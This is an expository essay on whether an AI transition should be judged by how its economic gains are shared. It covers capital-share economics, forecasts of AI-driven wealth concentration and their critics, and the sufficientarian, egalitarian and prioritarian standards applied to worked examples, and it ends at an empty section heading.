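# Fair Distribution of AI's Benefits as a Test of a Good Transition

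## What does it mean to judge an AI transition by how its gains are shared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human work at least as well as humans can. The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of it. Research on whether this period will go well has mostly focused on safety. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* for taxing the use of AI models, and observe that the safety field has concentrated on dangerous capabilities and paid much less attention to economic harm. But even an entirely safe transition could leave open who gets what AI produces.

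An AI transition could avoid catastrophe, keep humans in control of their machines, and raise world economic output to many times today's level, while a few thousand people in two countries own nearly all of the new wealth.

Some would call this a very large success, since the worst dangers are past and even a thin slice of such an economy could make everyone else richer than they are now. The blog Astral Codex Ten comes close to this view. Its *Open Thread 415* imagines a future in which everybody is richer than today and your neighbour owns "a 20% bigger moon", which might bother some people but would hurt little besides their pride. That inequality is much milder than the one above, though. The blogger wants people to fight the harsher scenarios, and the post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* treats capture by oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation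 and plenty.

Others would call the same outcome a failure. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to a scenario in which even the poor keep their property rights and the gap between rich and poor stops widening. It argues that a permanent underclass would still be very bad.

### How much reaches everyone else

Part of this quarrel is about how much world output grows, which the description leaves out. Suppose output rises tenfold, the few thousand owners take 95% of it, and everyone else divides the remaining 5% equally. Each person then gets half of today's world average income. According to *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the 2026 World Inequality Report, the poorest half of the world's adults now receive 8% of world income, or 16% of the average per head. Their incomes would roughly triple. The 40% of adults above them,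 billions of people who now get close to the world average, would lose about half of their income. If output rises a hundredfold instead, with the same split, everyone gets five times today's average, nearly what a typical member of the richest tenth gets now.

A *guaranteed floor* is a level of income or goods that nobody is allowed to fall below. In the tenfold case, the floor is half of today's average income, and in the hundredfold case it is five times today's average. It is an absolute standard because it concerns how much each person has, regardless of how much others have.

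The *Gini coefficient* measures only relative shares, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is about 0.95 in both of the cases above, although ordinary people are ten times richer in one than in the other. Today it is at least 0.59 for world income and 0.76 for world wealth, based on the shares that the World Inequality Report gives for the bottom half, the middle 40% and the top tenth. The true values are higher because this calculation ignores differences within each group.

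The *capital share* is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. It would approach 100% under full automation, the point at which no important good or service needs human labour any more. Governments have a stake in this number too, because so much of their revenue comes from taxing work. Irwin and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood a formula for the most that a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of GDP:

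(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε is an elasticity, roughly a measure of how much taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. With ε set at 1 for illustration, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5% of GDP when the capital share is 40%, and about 9% when it is 90%. At a 90% capital share, a state that wanted to pay for a guaranteed floor would have to raise most of the money from other sources.

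One case to consider is a *windfall*, meaning profits from AI large enough to be a noticeable share of world output. The World Inequality Report puts average income at nearly €14,000 a year for each of 8.2 billion people, or about €115 trillion in total. A company with profits equal to 1% of that total would make more than €1 trillion a year.

### Income, ownership, access and power

People who want to share AI's gains often mean different things by "gains." Some mean income, which is what someone receives each year. Others mean ownership, which is legal title to whatever produces the income, such as shares, chips or land. Gains can also mean access, which is the ability to use AI systems, or power, which is a say over what companies build and who may use it. People who have one of these often have the others, so it is easy to assume that sharing one shares the rest.

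Wealth is already distributed more unequally than income. The World Inequality Report finds that the poorest half of the world's adults receive 8% of income but own only 2% of wealth. Most of the difference comes from wages, which provide an income to people who own almost nothing. Full automation would eliminate those wages, and income would then go to owners unless somebody deliberately redirected it. Deliberate efforts to give people or countries a share that the market would not give them are called *benefit sharing*.

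Access to a technology can spread without any change in who owns it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the three-point seat belt with the obstetric forceps. The engineer Nils Bohlin invented the seat belt at Volvo in 1959, and Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it without paying royalties. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Both inventions had owners, but only Volvo let others use its design. Similarly, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use to train and run them.

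A recent case from South-East Asia shows that a company can own AI hardware and have access to it without having power over its supply or use. In November 2026 the US government extended its controls on advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, exporters will need a licence to ship such chips to any firm in those countries that is not headquartered in the United States. Data centres outside the US will also need a licence before they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. A Malaysian company may thus own its building and machines while officials in Washington decide whether it can buy more chips and whom it may serve.

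Sharing AI's financial gains does not in itself give people power over the technology. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that sharing the proceeds gives recipient countries the most flexibility but may do nothing for countries that want to help develop AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly distinguish benefit from control. Their central claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they treat as a stronger demand than an opportunity to benefit and as separate from any right to a say in governing it.

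A more radical doubt is whether legal ownership would still mean anything by then. *Dos Capital* cites several sceptics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who likens a human property claim against a superintelligent AI to a crayon note held up to the sea. His objection does not apply directly to the opening case, where humans keep control. A weaker version still applies, because shares have value only if those who can enforce the law are willing to honour them.

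### Concentration among people, firms and countries

Any of these goods can be concentrated at different scales, and a trend at one scale is weak evidence about the others. A recent example from outside AI is worldwide inequality in consumption, which *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) divides into gaps between countries and gaps within them. In 2000 the gaps between countries made up about 70% of the total. They have narrowed since, mainly because China and then India grew so fast. Inequality within countries has stayed about level on average, though the top tenth's share of spending fell from about 40% to 35% in India and rose from 31% to 33% in the United States.

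Income and wealth are already distributed very unequally among people. The World Inequality Report finds that the richest tenth of adults receive 53% of world income and own three-quarters of world wealth. On its figures, a member of the top tenth earns about 31 times as much as a member of the bottom half. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, who count spending instead of income, estimate a ratio of 18, down from around 40 in 2000. Both gaps are large, and they differ partly because rich people spend a smaller share of their income.

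According to the World Inequality Report, the richest one in a million adults, about 5,600 people, already hold 3% of the world's wealth, more than the whole bottom half. In the opening case, a group of about that size gets nearly everything the new economy adds. That would be a break with the present, even though billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year over the past three decades, compared with 3.4% for the bottom half. Whether AI would concentrate wealth that much without anyone intending it is a forecasting question.

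Concentration among firms is easiest to see in computing power, or compute, which developers need to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Concentration is even greater further up the supply chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that Nvidia chips provide over 60% of all AI compute and that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

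Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues write that the roughly half a million people with more than $30 million in assets dominate holdings of the AI businesses now driving growth, but they give no figure for that group's share. Even with a few dominant firms, ownership could be spread more widely, since millions of savers could hold the shares through their pensions.

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether one counts by location or by ownership. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The best-known AI developers are also owned in these two countries. Irwin and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American and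 DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese, with France's Mistral and the United Arab Emirates' G42 slightly behind. Revenue is less evenly divided than this list suggests. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

It can be hard even to say which country "has" a piece of the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records who occupies them. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

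Many people cannot use even a free AI system because they are not online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, do not use the internet. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

### What fairness does in a verdict

People could agree on all of these figures and still judge the opening case differently, because they disagree about the role fair sharing should play.

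Fair distribution might be a necessary condition of a good transition. If so, a transition that leaves most people out has failed, however much growth or safety it brings. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's language of entitlement suggests this view, because if everyone has a claim to benefit, a transition that ignores the claim wrongs those who hold it. Their condition requires material benefit for all but does not, by itself, require equal shares, so a very unequal world with a generous minimum for everyone might meet it. Egalitarians, who care how people fare compared with one another, would set a different condition.

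Fairness might also be one of several criteria for grading a transition. In *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) name four considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy, which are efficiency, allocation, population and process. They call their approach a "vector field" because it describes directions of improvement from many moral starting points without first settling on one ideal. By these criteria, the opening case does well on some counts and badly on allocation, and spreading the same wealth somewhat more widely would improve it. The difficulty is that anyone who grades this way has to say how much lost growth or added risk a fairer division is worth.

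Sharing might instead matter as a means. Clare and colleagues report that some analysts favour it because it could ease a dangerous race, since a government that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from coming second. Others would use access to AI to reward countries that adopt common safety standards. These arguments depend on evidence about the effects of sharing, which could also count against it. Clare and colleagues warn that distributing advanced systems, or the resources to build them, might spread the ability to misuse them and intensify competition.

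An indispensable means is easy to mistake for something people value for its own sake. In the discussion under *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, one commenter insists that the only good future is one equal enough for society to keep inequality from growing out of control again. The commenter has a practical reason for this seemingly absolute moral claim, expecting the rich to buy laws that squeeze everyone else. Someone replying agrees about the danger and restates the post's position that a permanent underclass would be bad even if the rich never did this. Proof that the few thousand owners would never abuse their position should therefore reassure the commenter, but it would not answer the post's objection.

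## Would advanced AI concentrate wealth if nothing were done?

In the opening case, a few thousand people own nearly all of the new wealth. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that ordinary saving and investment could lead to something like this without anyone seizing anything. Their essay starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow through the generations unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. His reason was that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. The standard view among economists is that he was wrong about the past. Trammell and Patel agree, but they think his claim will probably hold in the future because of AI.

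### How machines could end the correction

Suppose rich families save so much that the stock of machines grows faster than the workforce. As long as machines need people to run them, each extra machine adds less than the last one did, so the return on capital falls. Workers become scarcer relative to machines, and their wages rise. If returns fall faster than the stock of machines grows, owners as a group earn less than before, even though each was trying to get richer. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert, who dig so many new ones that water becomes almost free.

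If a machine can also do the worker's job, a new robot needs no operator, so it is nearly as useful as the one before. Returns on robots therefore fall little as their number grows, owners' income grows faster than wages, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

Economists capture the difference between these two worlds in one number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how strongly firms switch from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to that cost and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. A standard production function with constant elasticity shows how much depends on it:

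Y = [0.3K^ρ + 0.7L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and 0.3 is the weight on capital. If markets pay capital and labour what the last unit of each adds to output, the capital share is:

0.3K^ρ / (0.3K^ρ + 0.7L^ρ)

With K and L both at 1, capital's share is 30% whatever σ is. If capital then increases to 100 while labour stays at 1, the share depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and capital's term shrinks from 0.3 to 0.003 while labour's stays at 0.7. Capital's share falls to 0.003/0.703, or about 0.4%. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, capital's term grows to 3, and its share rises to 3/3.7, or about 81%. If σ is 1, the share stays at 30%.

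| | Start (K = 1) | K = 100, σ = 0.5 | K = 100, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.42 | 13.69 |
| Wage | 0.70 | 1.42 | 2.59 |
| Total capital income | 0.30 | 0.006 | 11.10 |
| Capital share | 30% | 0.4% | 81% |

Wages rise in both cases, and they rise more when σ is 2, even though workers' share of output then falls from 70% to 19%. Workers can therefore get richer even as capital's share rises sharply, though perhaps not at every elasticity. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3.

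### What today's elasticity can tell us

Most estimates put the present elasticity, σ, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which Knoblach and colleagues found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as the formula predicts when σ is below 1.

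Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which would be strange if machines could already replace it. A firm with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% better as from making the workers 1% better. Frontier economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries, which also suggests that machines could not reproduce without workers, since growth would otherwise have sped up with each advance in technology.

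Piketty's contrary evidence is that mid-20th-century Britain and France had both relatively little capital and a low capital share. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Rognlie, who argues that the pattern reverses once one leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and prices.

The historical estimates all concern machines that needed people. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, notes that the estimates it uses are for traditional capital rather than AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) suggests that an economy may not even have a single, stable elasticity to measure. The historical estimates show how large a break with the past the forecast requires, but they can't rule one out, because Trammell and Patel argue that AI will change the elasticity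 itself.

### From a high capital share to unequal incomes

If nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of income will follow the distribution of ownership. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. If everyone's savings held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100% would raise the income Gini to around 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

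People hold different mixes of assets, though. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house does not help make chips, robots or energy. Shares in companies are more likely to gain value, and their ownership is far more concentrated. In 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of household-held public shares, the next 9% owned 39%, and the poorer half owned 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for public shares at well over 0.9. They expect AI start-ups to gain even more, and most people cannot buy into a start-up while it is private. Private firms have grown from 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

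That would already be extreme, but the gaps would stop growing if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth. Trammell and Patel think the first two conditions are especially likely to fail.

Some people save more than others, and the effect compounds. Take two families with equal wealth who live entirely on their investments. Both earn 10% a year, but one saves half of that and the other four-fifths, so their fortunes grow by 5% and 8% a year. After a century the thriftier family is about 17 times as rich. Today the other family could catch up by working, and other people's saving would raise its wages, but full automation would remove that option.

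Richer investors may also earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If the thriftier family in the example also earned 12% instead of 10%, it would end the century about 73 times as rich as the other family.

Private markets may widen this difference. When a company's value lies more in secret technology than in equipment, outsiders struggle to value it, and small investors will pay less for it than large ones who can investigate. New founders now regularly overtake the heirs of old fortunes, which slows the concentration of wealth across generations. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems start the companies and investors own the systems.

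They say the people who would end up owning most are those who start out richest, are the most patient, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to carrying on in the same way. The right amount of risk is roughly what the Kelly rule prescribes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Investors who take less risk fall behind, and those who take more tend to go bust. If everyone had the same saving rate and opportunities, investors close to this rule would almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

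Commitment matters because heirs have often squandered large fortunes. A family trust can stop them from spending the principal. Charitable foundations might grow in the same way, since US law requires them to spend only 5% of their assets a year, and Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than that.

These results depend on a small difference lasting for generations. Trammell has since sounded less worried about unequal returns. In a conversation with the economist Alex Imas, hosted by Patel, he said that it is already not very hard to invest in the market as a whole, and guessed that it would become easier. Even if everyone earned the same returns, wealth could still diverge because some people save more than others.

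### The end of catch-up growth

The poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' underused labour. A poor country can import existing equipment and methods, and its workers soon produce much more. Under full automation the equipment would run without those workers, so investors would have no particular reason to build where labour is cheap. Countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with, and the recent narrowing of gaps between countries would slow or stop.

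Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that some countries could lose in absolute terms even if world output rises. Many developing countries pay for their imports by exporting goods that rely on abundant labour or natural resources. AI that reduces the need for both would lower the price of these exports relative to imports, so these countries could afford less.

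Within one country, a government can tax those who gain and compensate those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution does this across borders on the scale required. They do not think every developing country would lose. China's economy, for instance, may have changed enough for it to gain. They also stress how uncertain AI's effects are, and suggest that poorer countries could steer technology towards uses that employ people, such as in farming and services.

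Oil and minerals would help only a few countries. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its energy, but they estimate that natural resources account for only about 5% of world income. The poorest countries would therefore get only about that share even if they owned every mine and oil field on Earth. In practice, foreigners own much of these resources, including about half in South Africa.

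A more hopeful possibility is that AI itself spreads quickly. Imas told Patel that if freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, poor countries will soon have them too, and might skip stages of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking. He also described a world in which rich countries automate the production of goods they now import and poor countries fall behind, and he said economists have done too little work on the question. Cheap labour keeps its advantage until robots can do the same work for less, so catch-up growth could continue for many years after rich countries automate office work.

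### What the critics dispute

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that easy substitution could greatly raise the capital share, but in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) he objects to the inference that it will therefore reach 100%. It could get there if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if capital grew without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on one more machine to stay above what investors demand, however many machines already exist. Investors need compensation for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and for the value their machines lose. Fast progress increases that loss because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, the return has to exceed 33% forever.

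In the worked example, the outcome depends heavily on this hurdle. With σ at 2, the return on an extra unit of capital falls from 30% at the start to 11% when K is 100, and it never drops below 9%. Investors who need 8% will keep building forever, and the capital share will approach 100%. Investors who need 10% will stop when K reaches 441, with a capital share of 90%. If they need 12%, they will stop when K reaches 49, with a capital share of 75%. The 9% comes from the numbers chosen for the illustration, so we can't use it to judge whether real AI capital would clear Albrecht's 33%. Trammell and Patel expect much higher returns than today's, but nobody can measure those returns until such an economy exists.

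Whether capital's share of income is very high or total may not matter much for inequality. If capital income were divided in the same proportions as American households' ownership of public shares, the richest 1% would get 54% of all income from capital at a capital share of 100%, and 43% at a share of 80%. Albrecht's objection is stronger against Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a global progressive tax on capital. He argues that savers would respond by funding fewer machines, which would lower wages while people still work.

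In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes almost the opposite objection. He thinks the conclusion follows easily from the premises, but that the premises are unlikely. They require humans to survive, keep ownership of most capital, invest sensibly in a world they barely understand, and have their property respected without limit. If AIs are allowed to own property, he expects the best investors among them to end up with nearly all of it. Even if humans keep control, as in the opening case, they might let AI systems own assets, and a forecast of how wealth is divided between rich and poor humans would then miss the main change.

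Mowshowitz also questions the assumption that nothing would be done. If democratic control lasted while inequality became extreme, he would expect voters to redistribute wealth on a massive scale. Trammell and Patel forecast what would happen without strong redistribution or unprecedented generosity from the rich, and leave open how likely that condition is.

Others, such as Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, think people will keep paying for work done by humans. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later, but people moved into new and better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described. Thompson expects this to happen again, with a growing market for art, companionship and entertainment that buyers value because a human provides them.

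Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, has some experimental support for this. He told Patel about a study in which people paid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot and the price of the AI print did not change. This suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. He thinks the same preference could keep doctors employed to deliver diagnoses after machines take over the rest of the job, but he stresses that economists lack the data to say how many jobs are like this.

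The production formula also fits this dispute if K stands for machine-made goods and L for human services. If people tire quickly of machine-made goods, then after a hundredfold increase in those goods they will spend almost all their money on human services, and the labour share will rise. Trammell accepts that this could happen, so even fully automating the production of most goods has an ambiguous effect on the overall capital share.

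He still guesses that the share will go to capital, because new products keep appearing. Someone in medieval Mongolia who knew only horses, yurts and yogurt, not foreseeing what else there would be to buy, might have predicted that rich people would one day spend nearly all their money on singers. He adds that people who never tire of what capital can buy will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, so their tastes will count for more than the average person's.

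Some economists doubt that AI will ever remove the need for labour in production, or expect this to take a long time. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews this literature and finds that different assumptions lead to very different forecasts. Acemoglu's 2025 estimates of near-term productivity gains are modest, and Jones contrasts a future of explosive growth with one in which bottlenecks limit growth. If machines do nine-tenths of a job cheaply and the last tenth still needs a person, that person's time may become more valuable. Trammell told Patel that nothing has yet been fully automated in the relevant sense. Even in American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income when the whole supply chain is counted.

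This protects workers only if the bottleneck lasts. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines take over one task after another, and the capital share approaches 100% even when the tasks are complements. Spending shifts towards the tasks that people still do, but machines take over those tasks too quickly for the shift to preserve workers' share of income. Trammell also suggests that bottlenecks could work against people. A person who does one step in a very fast automated process may slow it down or introduce errors, so a firm might prefer to have no person in the process.

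A bottleneck could remain after AGI but not after full automation. Much of the disagreement about the labour share is about how long the world would take to get from one to the other.

### What the 2026 figures measure

Workers' share of income is falling in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts it at 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Fortune (2026) reported 53.8% for a year earlier, and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reported 63.9% for early 2000. The series, which FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) also carries, covers only nonfarm businesses, although both outlets call it a share of GDP.

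The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that hourly compensation rose by 1.0% after inflation over the past year while output per hour rose by 2.1%, so workers received a smaller share of what they produced. An elasticity somewhat above 1 would produce this pattern, but so would several causes unrelated to AI. GDN Online lists weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad alongside automation, and mentions AI only as a potential factor.

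Most of the decline since 2000, about 10 of the 11 percentage points, had also happened by the third quarter of 2025. The latest annual drop of 0.8 points is twice the average since 2000, but one year is a short record, and the Bureau revises its numbers. Popular Information gave 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, a figure the Bureau must have since raised, because the record low is now 53.0%. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting may explain some or even all of the longer decline. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites Rognlie's related caution that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and from firms' power to charge more than their costs.

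Employment figures show little sign of mass replacement of workers so far. According to Imas, the share of prime-working-age Americans who have jobs is at its highest since 2000, and analysts at Yale's Budget Lab find barely any effect of AI on the labour market as a whole. These findings are compatible with Trammell and Patel's forecast, which concerns a later stage of automation, but they don't support it.

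There is less evidence on who holds AI equity. The breakdown of share ownership that Trammell and Patel use dates from 2023, covers all listed companies, and leaves out private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trammell told Patel that private companies make up well under 20% of the market value of American firms above a small size, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably go public soon. That would let pension funds and small savers buy shares, but it would do less for the 42% of Americans who, as of 2022, owned no shares at all.

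## Is the standard enough for everyone, equality, or priority for the worst off?

Suppose an economy has ten people, and each needs an income of 100 a year to have enough. The economy could develop in three ways.

| | Nine people get | One person gets | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 each | 100 | 1,000 |
| World B | 150 each | 1,000,000 | 1,001,350 |
| World C | 90 each | 2,000,000 | 2,000,810 |

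World A represents an economy without AGI. In World B, AI has made everyone richer and one owner enormously richer. In World C, the owner has twice as much as in B, and the other nine people are slightly poorer than in A.

Anyone who cares only about total income will rank C first, then B, then A. Under most of the main philosophical standards, B is better than C. The standards differ on whether B is better than A and whether B is good enough.

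### Enough for everyone

Sufficientarianism is the view that everyone should have enough, and that who gets the rest does not matter. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote its best-known defence, *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), in which he argued that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some people had more than others. He thought poverty troubles us because poor people have too little, and that we mistake this for an objection to the gap between rich and poor. In his view, people have enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with no more than they have, which takes more than bare survival.

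Roger Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, uses compassion to justify the view that everyone should have enough. An impartial spectator would feel compassion for people who are badly off and would put them first, but would feel none for people above a certain level of well-being. Crisp imagines offering fine wine either to the rich of Beverly Hills or to their even richer neighbours. He sees no reason to favour the first group, even though they are worse off.

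Sufficientarians rank World C last, because nine people there fall short of 100. Everyone has enough in both A and B, so a sufficientarian could call them tied or could prefer B because people have more in it. Crisp would prefer B, since he thinks benefits above the line still count, though the worse off get no priority there.

The philosopher Paula Casal (2007) split sufficientarianism into a positive and a negative thesis. The positive thesis, quoted in *Why not More Equality?*, stresses "the importance of people living above a certain threshold". The negative thesis denies that certain further distributive requirements matter, such as equality above the threshold.

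Only the negative thesis implies that the inequality in World B is acceptable. Someone who accepts just the positive thesis has a strong objection to World C but need not take any view about World B. Many egalitarians accept the positive thesis too. So anyone who argues that trillionaires will not matter once everybody has enough needs a separate argument for the negative thesis, and Frankfurt's point about poverty does not provide one. If the ten people in World B had built the machines together and one then took the million, the other nine could reasonably object, even though they all had enough.

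Axelsen and Nielsen also describe an intermediate position, the "shift thesis", which they credit to Liam Shields. It holds that inequalities above the threshold matter much less than those below it but may still matter. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes people who are indifferent to inequality above the threshold from those who are agnostic about it, and counts Shields among the agnostics. An agnostic would secure the guaranteed floor first and argue about the million afterwards.

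### Equality

Egalitarians think it matters how people fare compared with one another. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin holds that it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Judged by equality alone, A is best, B second and C worst.

The Gini coefficient is nearly the same in B and C, at about 0.90, the highest value possible in a group of ten, although the gap between the owner and everyone else doubles. Temkin thinks such gaps matter. If some people are at level 10 and others at 20, and both groups then rise a hundredfold, the Gini coefficient stays the same but the gap grows from 10 to 1,000. Temkin thinks the inequality is worse after the rise, though he accepts that people may well prefer the richer society overall.

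Almost no egalitarian cares only about equality. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes strong egalitarians from moderates. Strong egalitarians think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it harms nobody, while moderates think the gains always outweigh the inequality in such cases. A moderate therefore prefers B to A, but can still prefer A to C, where nine people lose. A strong egalitarian might prefer A to B.

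Parfit defends the moderates by arguing that when nobody loses, inequality can grow a lot only if the better off gain a lot, so the benefit and the badness of the inequality grow roughly together. In a footnote he mentions a possible counterexample from Shelly Kagan, in which a very few people become far better off than everyone else, a case that closely resembles concentrated AI wealth. Suppose eight billion people all have a well-being of 100 and 5,600 of them rise to 200. Average well-being rises by only 0.00007, yet nearly everyone is now 100 points behind the best off. Parfit replies that it is more plausible to compare people with the average. Nearly everyone is then only 0.00007 behind, so the loss of equality is tiny too. Moderates who compare people with the best off cannot give this reply.

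Egalitarians also differ about whether inequality is bad in itself or only wrong when someone is responsible for it. Parfit imagines that we are about to divide some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. People who think inequality is bad in itself have a reason to redistribute the resources equally. People who think only that we must be fair when we divide things may have no reason to act. Trammell and Patel's forecast, in which ordinary saving concentrates wealth without anyone seizing it, is a little like the gust of wind, but the concentration depends on property and tax laws that people choose to keep.

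### Priority for the worst off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike egalitarians, prioritarians do not compare people with one another. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian cares about the nine people in World C because they have only 90, and would care just as much if the owner did not exist.

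One way to give priority to the worst off is to add up the logarithms of people's incomes instead of the incomes themselves. An extra unit of income then counts 10,000 times as much for someone who has 100 as for someone who has 1,000,000. With logarithms to base 10, World A scores 20.0, B scores 25.6 and C scores 23.9, so B comes first and A last.

C beats A even though nine of the ten people are worse off in C, because the owner gains 4.3 on the logarithmic scale while the nine lose 0.046 each, or 0.41 together. A prioritarian who finds this unacceptable can discount gains to the rich more steeply. If the value of an extra unit falls with the square of a person's income, A is very slightly ahead, and any steeper discount puts A clearly ahead.

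Parfit's priority view, which is about benefits rather than money, gives a good reason to go beyond the logarithm. He distinguishes two reasons to favour the poor. The first, which even utilitarians accept, is that money usually does less good for people who already have a lot. Prioritarians add that the same amount of good matters less when it goes to someone better off. If the logarithm captures only the declining usefulness of money, a prioritarian needs to further discount gains to people who are better off.

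The steepest possible discount gives the worst off absolute priority. In Crisp's example, one person is in serious pain and 1,000 others are in pain almost as bad. Under absolute priority, it would be better to give the worst-off person a chocolate than to relieve the pain of all the others. Crisp considers this almost as absurd as making people worse off for the sake of equality. He thinks the more plausible version of priority also counts how many people benefit and by how much.

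John Rawls's *difference principle* is close to absolute priority. It permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. According to Parfit, it differs from plain absolute priority because it applies only to the basic structure of society, comes with other principles that require equal liberty and equality of opportunity, and concerns a representative member of the worst-off group rather than each individual. The worst-off group gets 150 in World B, 100 in A and 90 in C, so under the difference principle B is best, followed by A and then C.

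But the difference principle requires more than improving on World A. As Parfit reads Rawls, an inequality harms the worst-off group if they could have been better off without it. A 1% tax on the owner in World B would raise 10,000, or about 1,111 for each of the other nine people, increasing their incomes from 150 to 1,261. World B therefore satisfies the principle only if even a tax that small would somehow leave the nine with no more money.

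Suppose instead that the nine people had 100, as in World A, and the owner's million could not go to anyone else. Parfit finds three incompatible answers to such cases in Rawls's book. In one passage equality is preferable, in a diagram the two outcomes are equally good, and elsewhere the unequal outcome is better. Parfit thinks Rawls's argument supports the last answer. In that argument, people choose principles without knowing who they will be, and someone in that position would want to keep the chance of being the owner.

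### A ceiling as well as a floor

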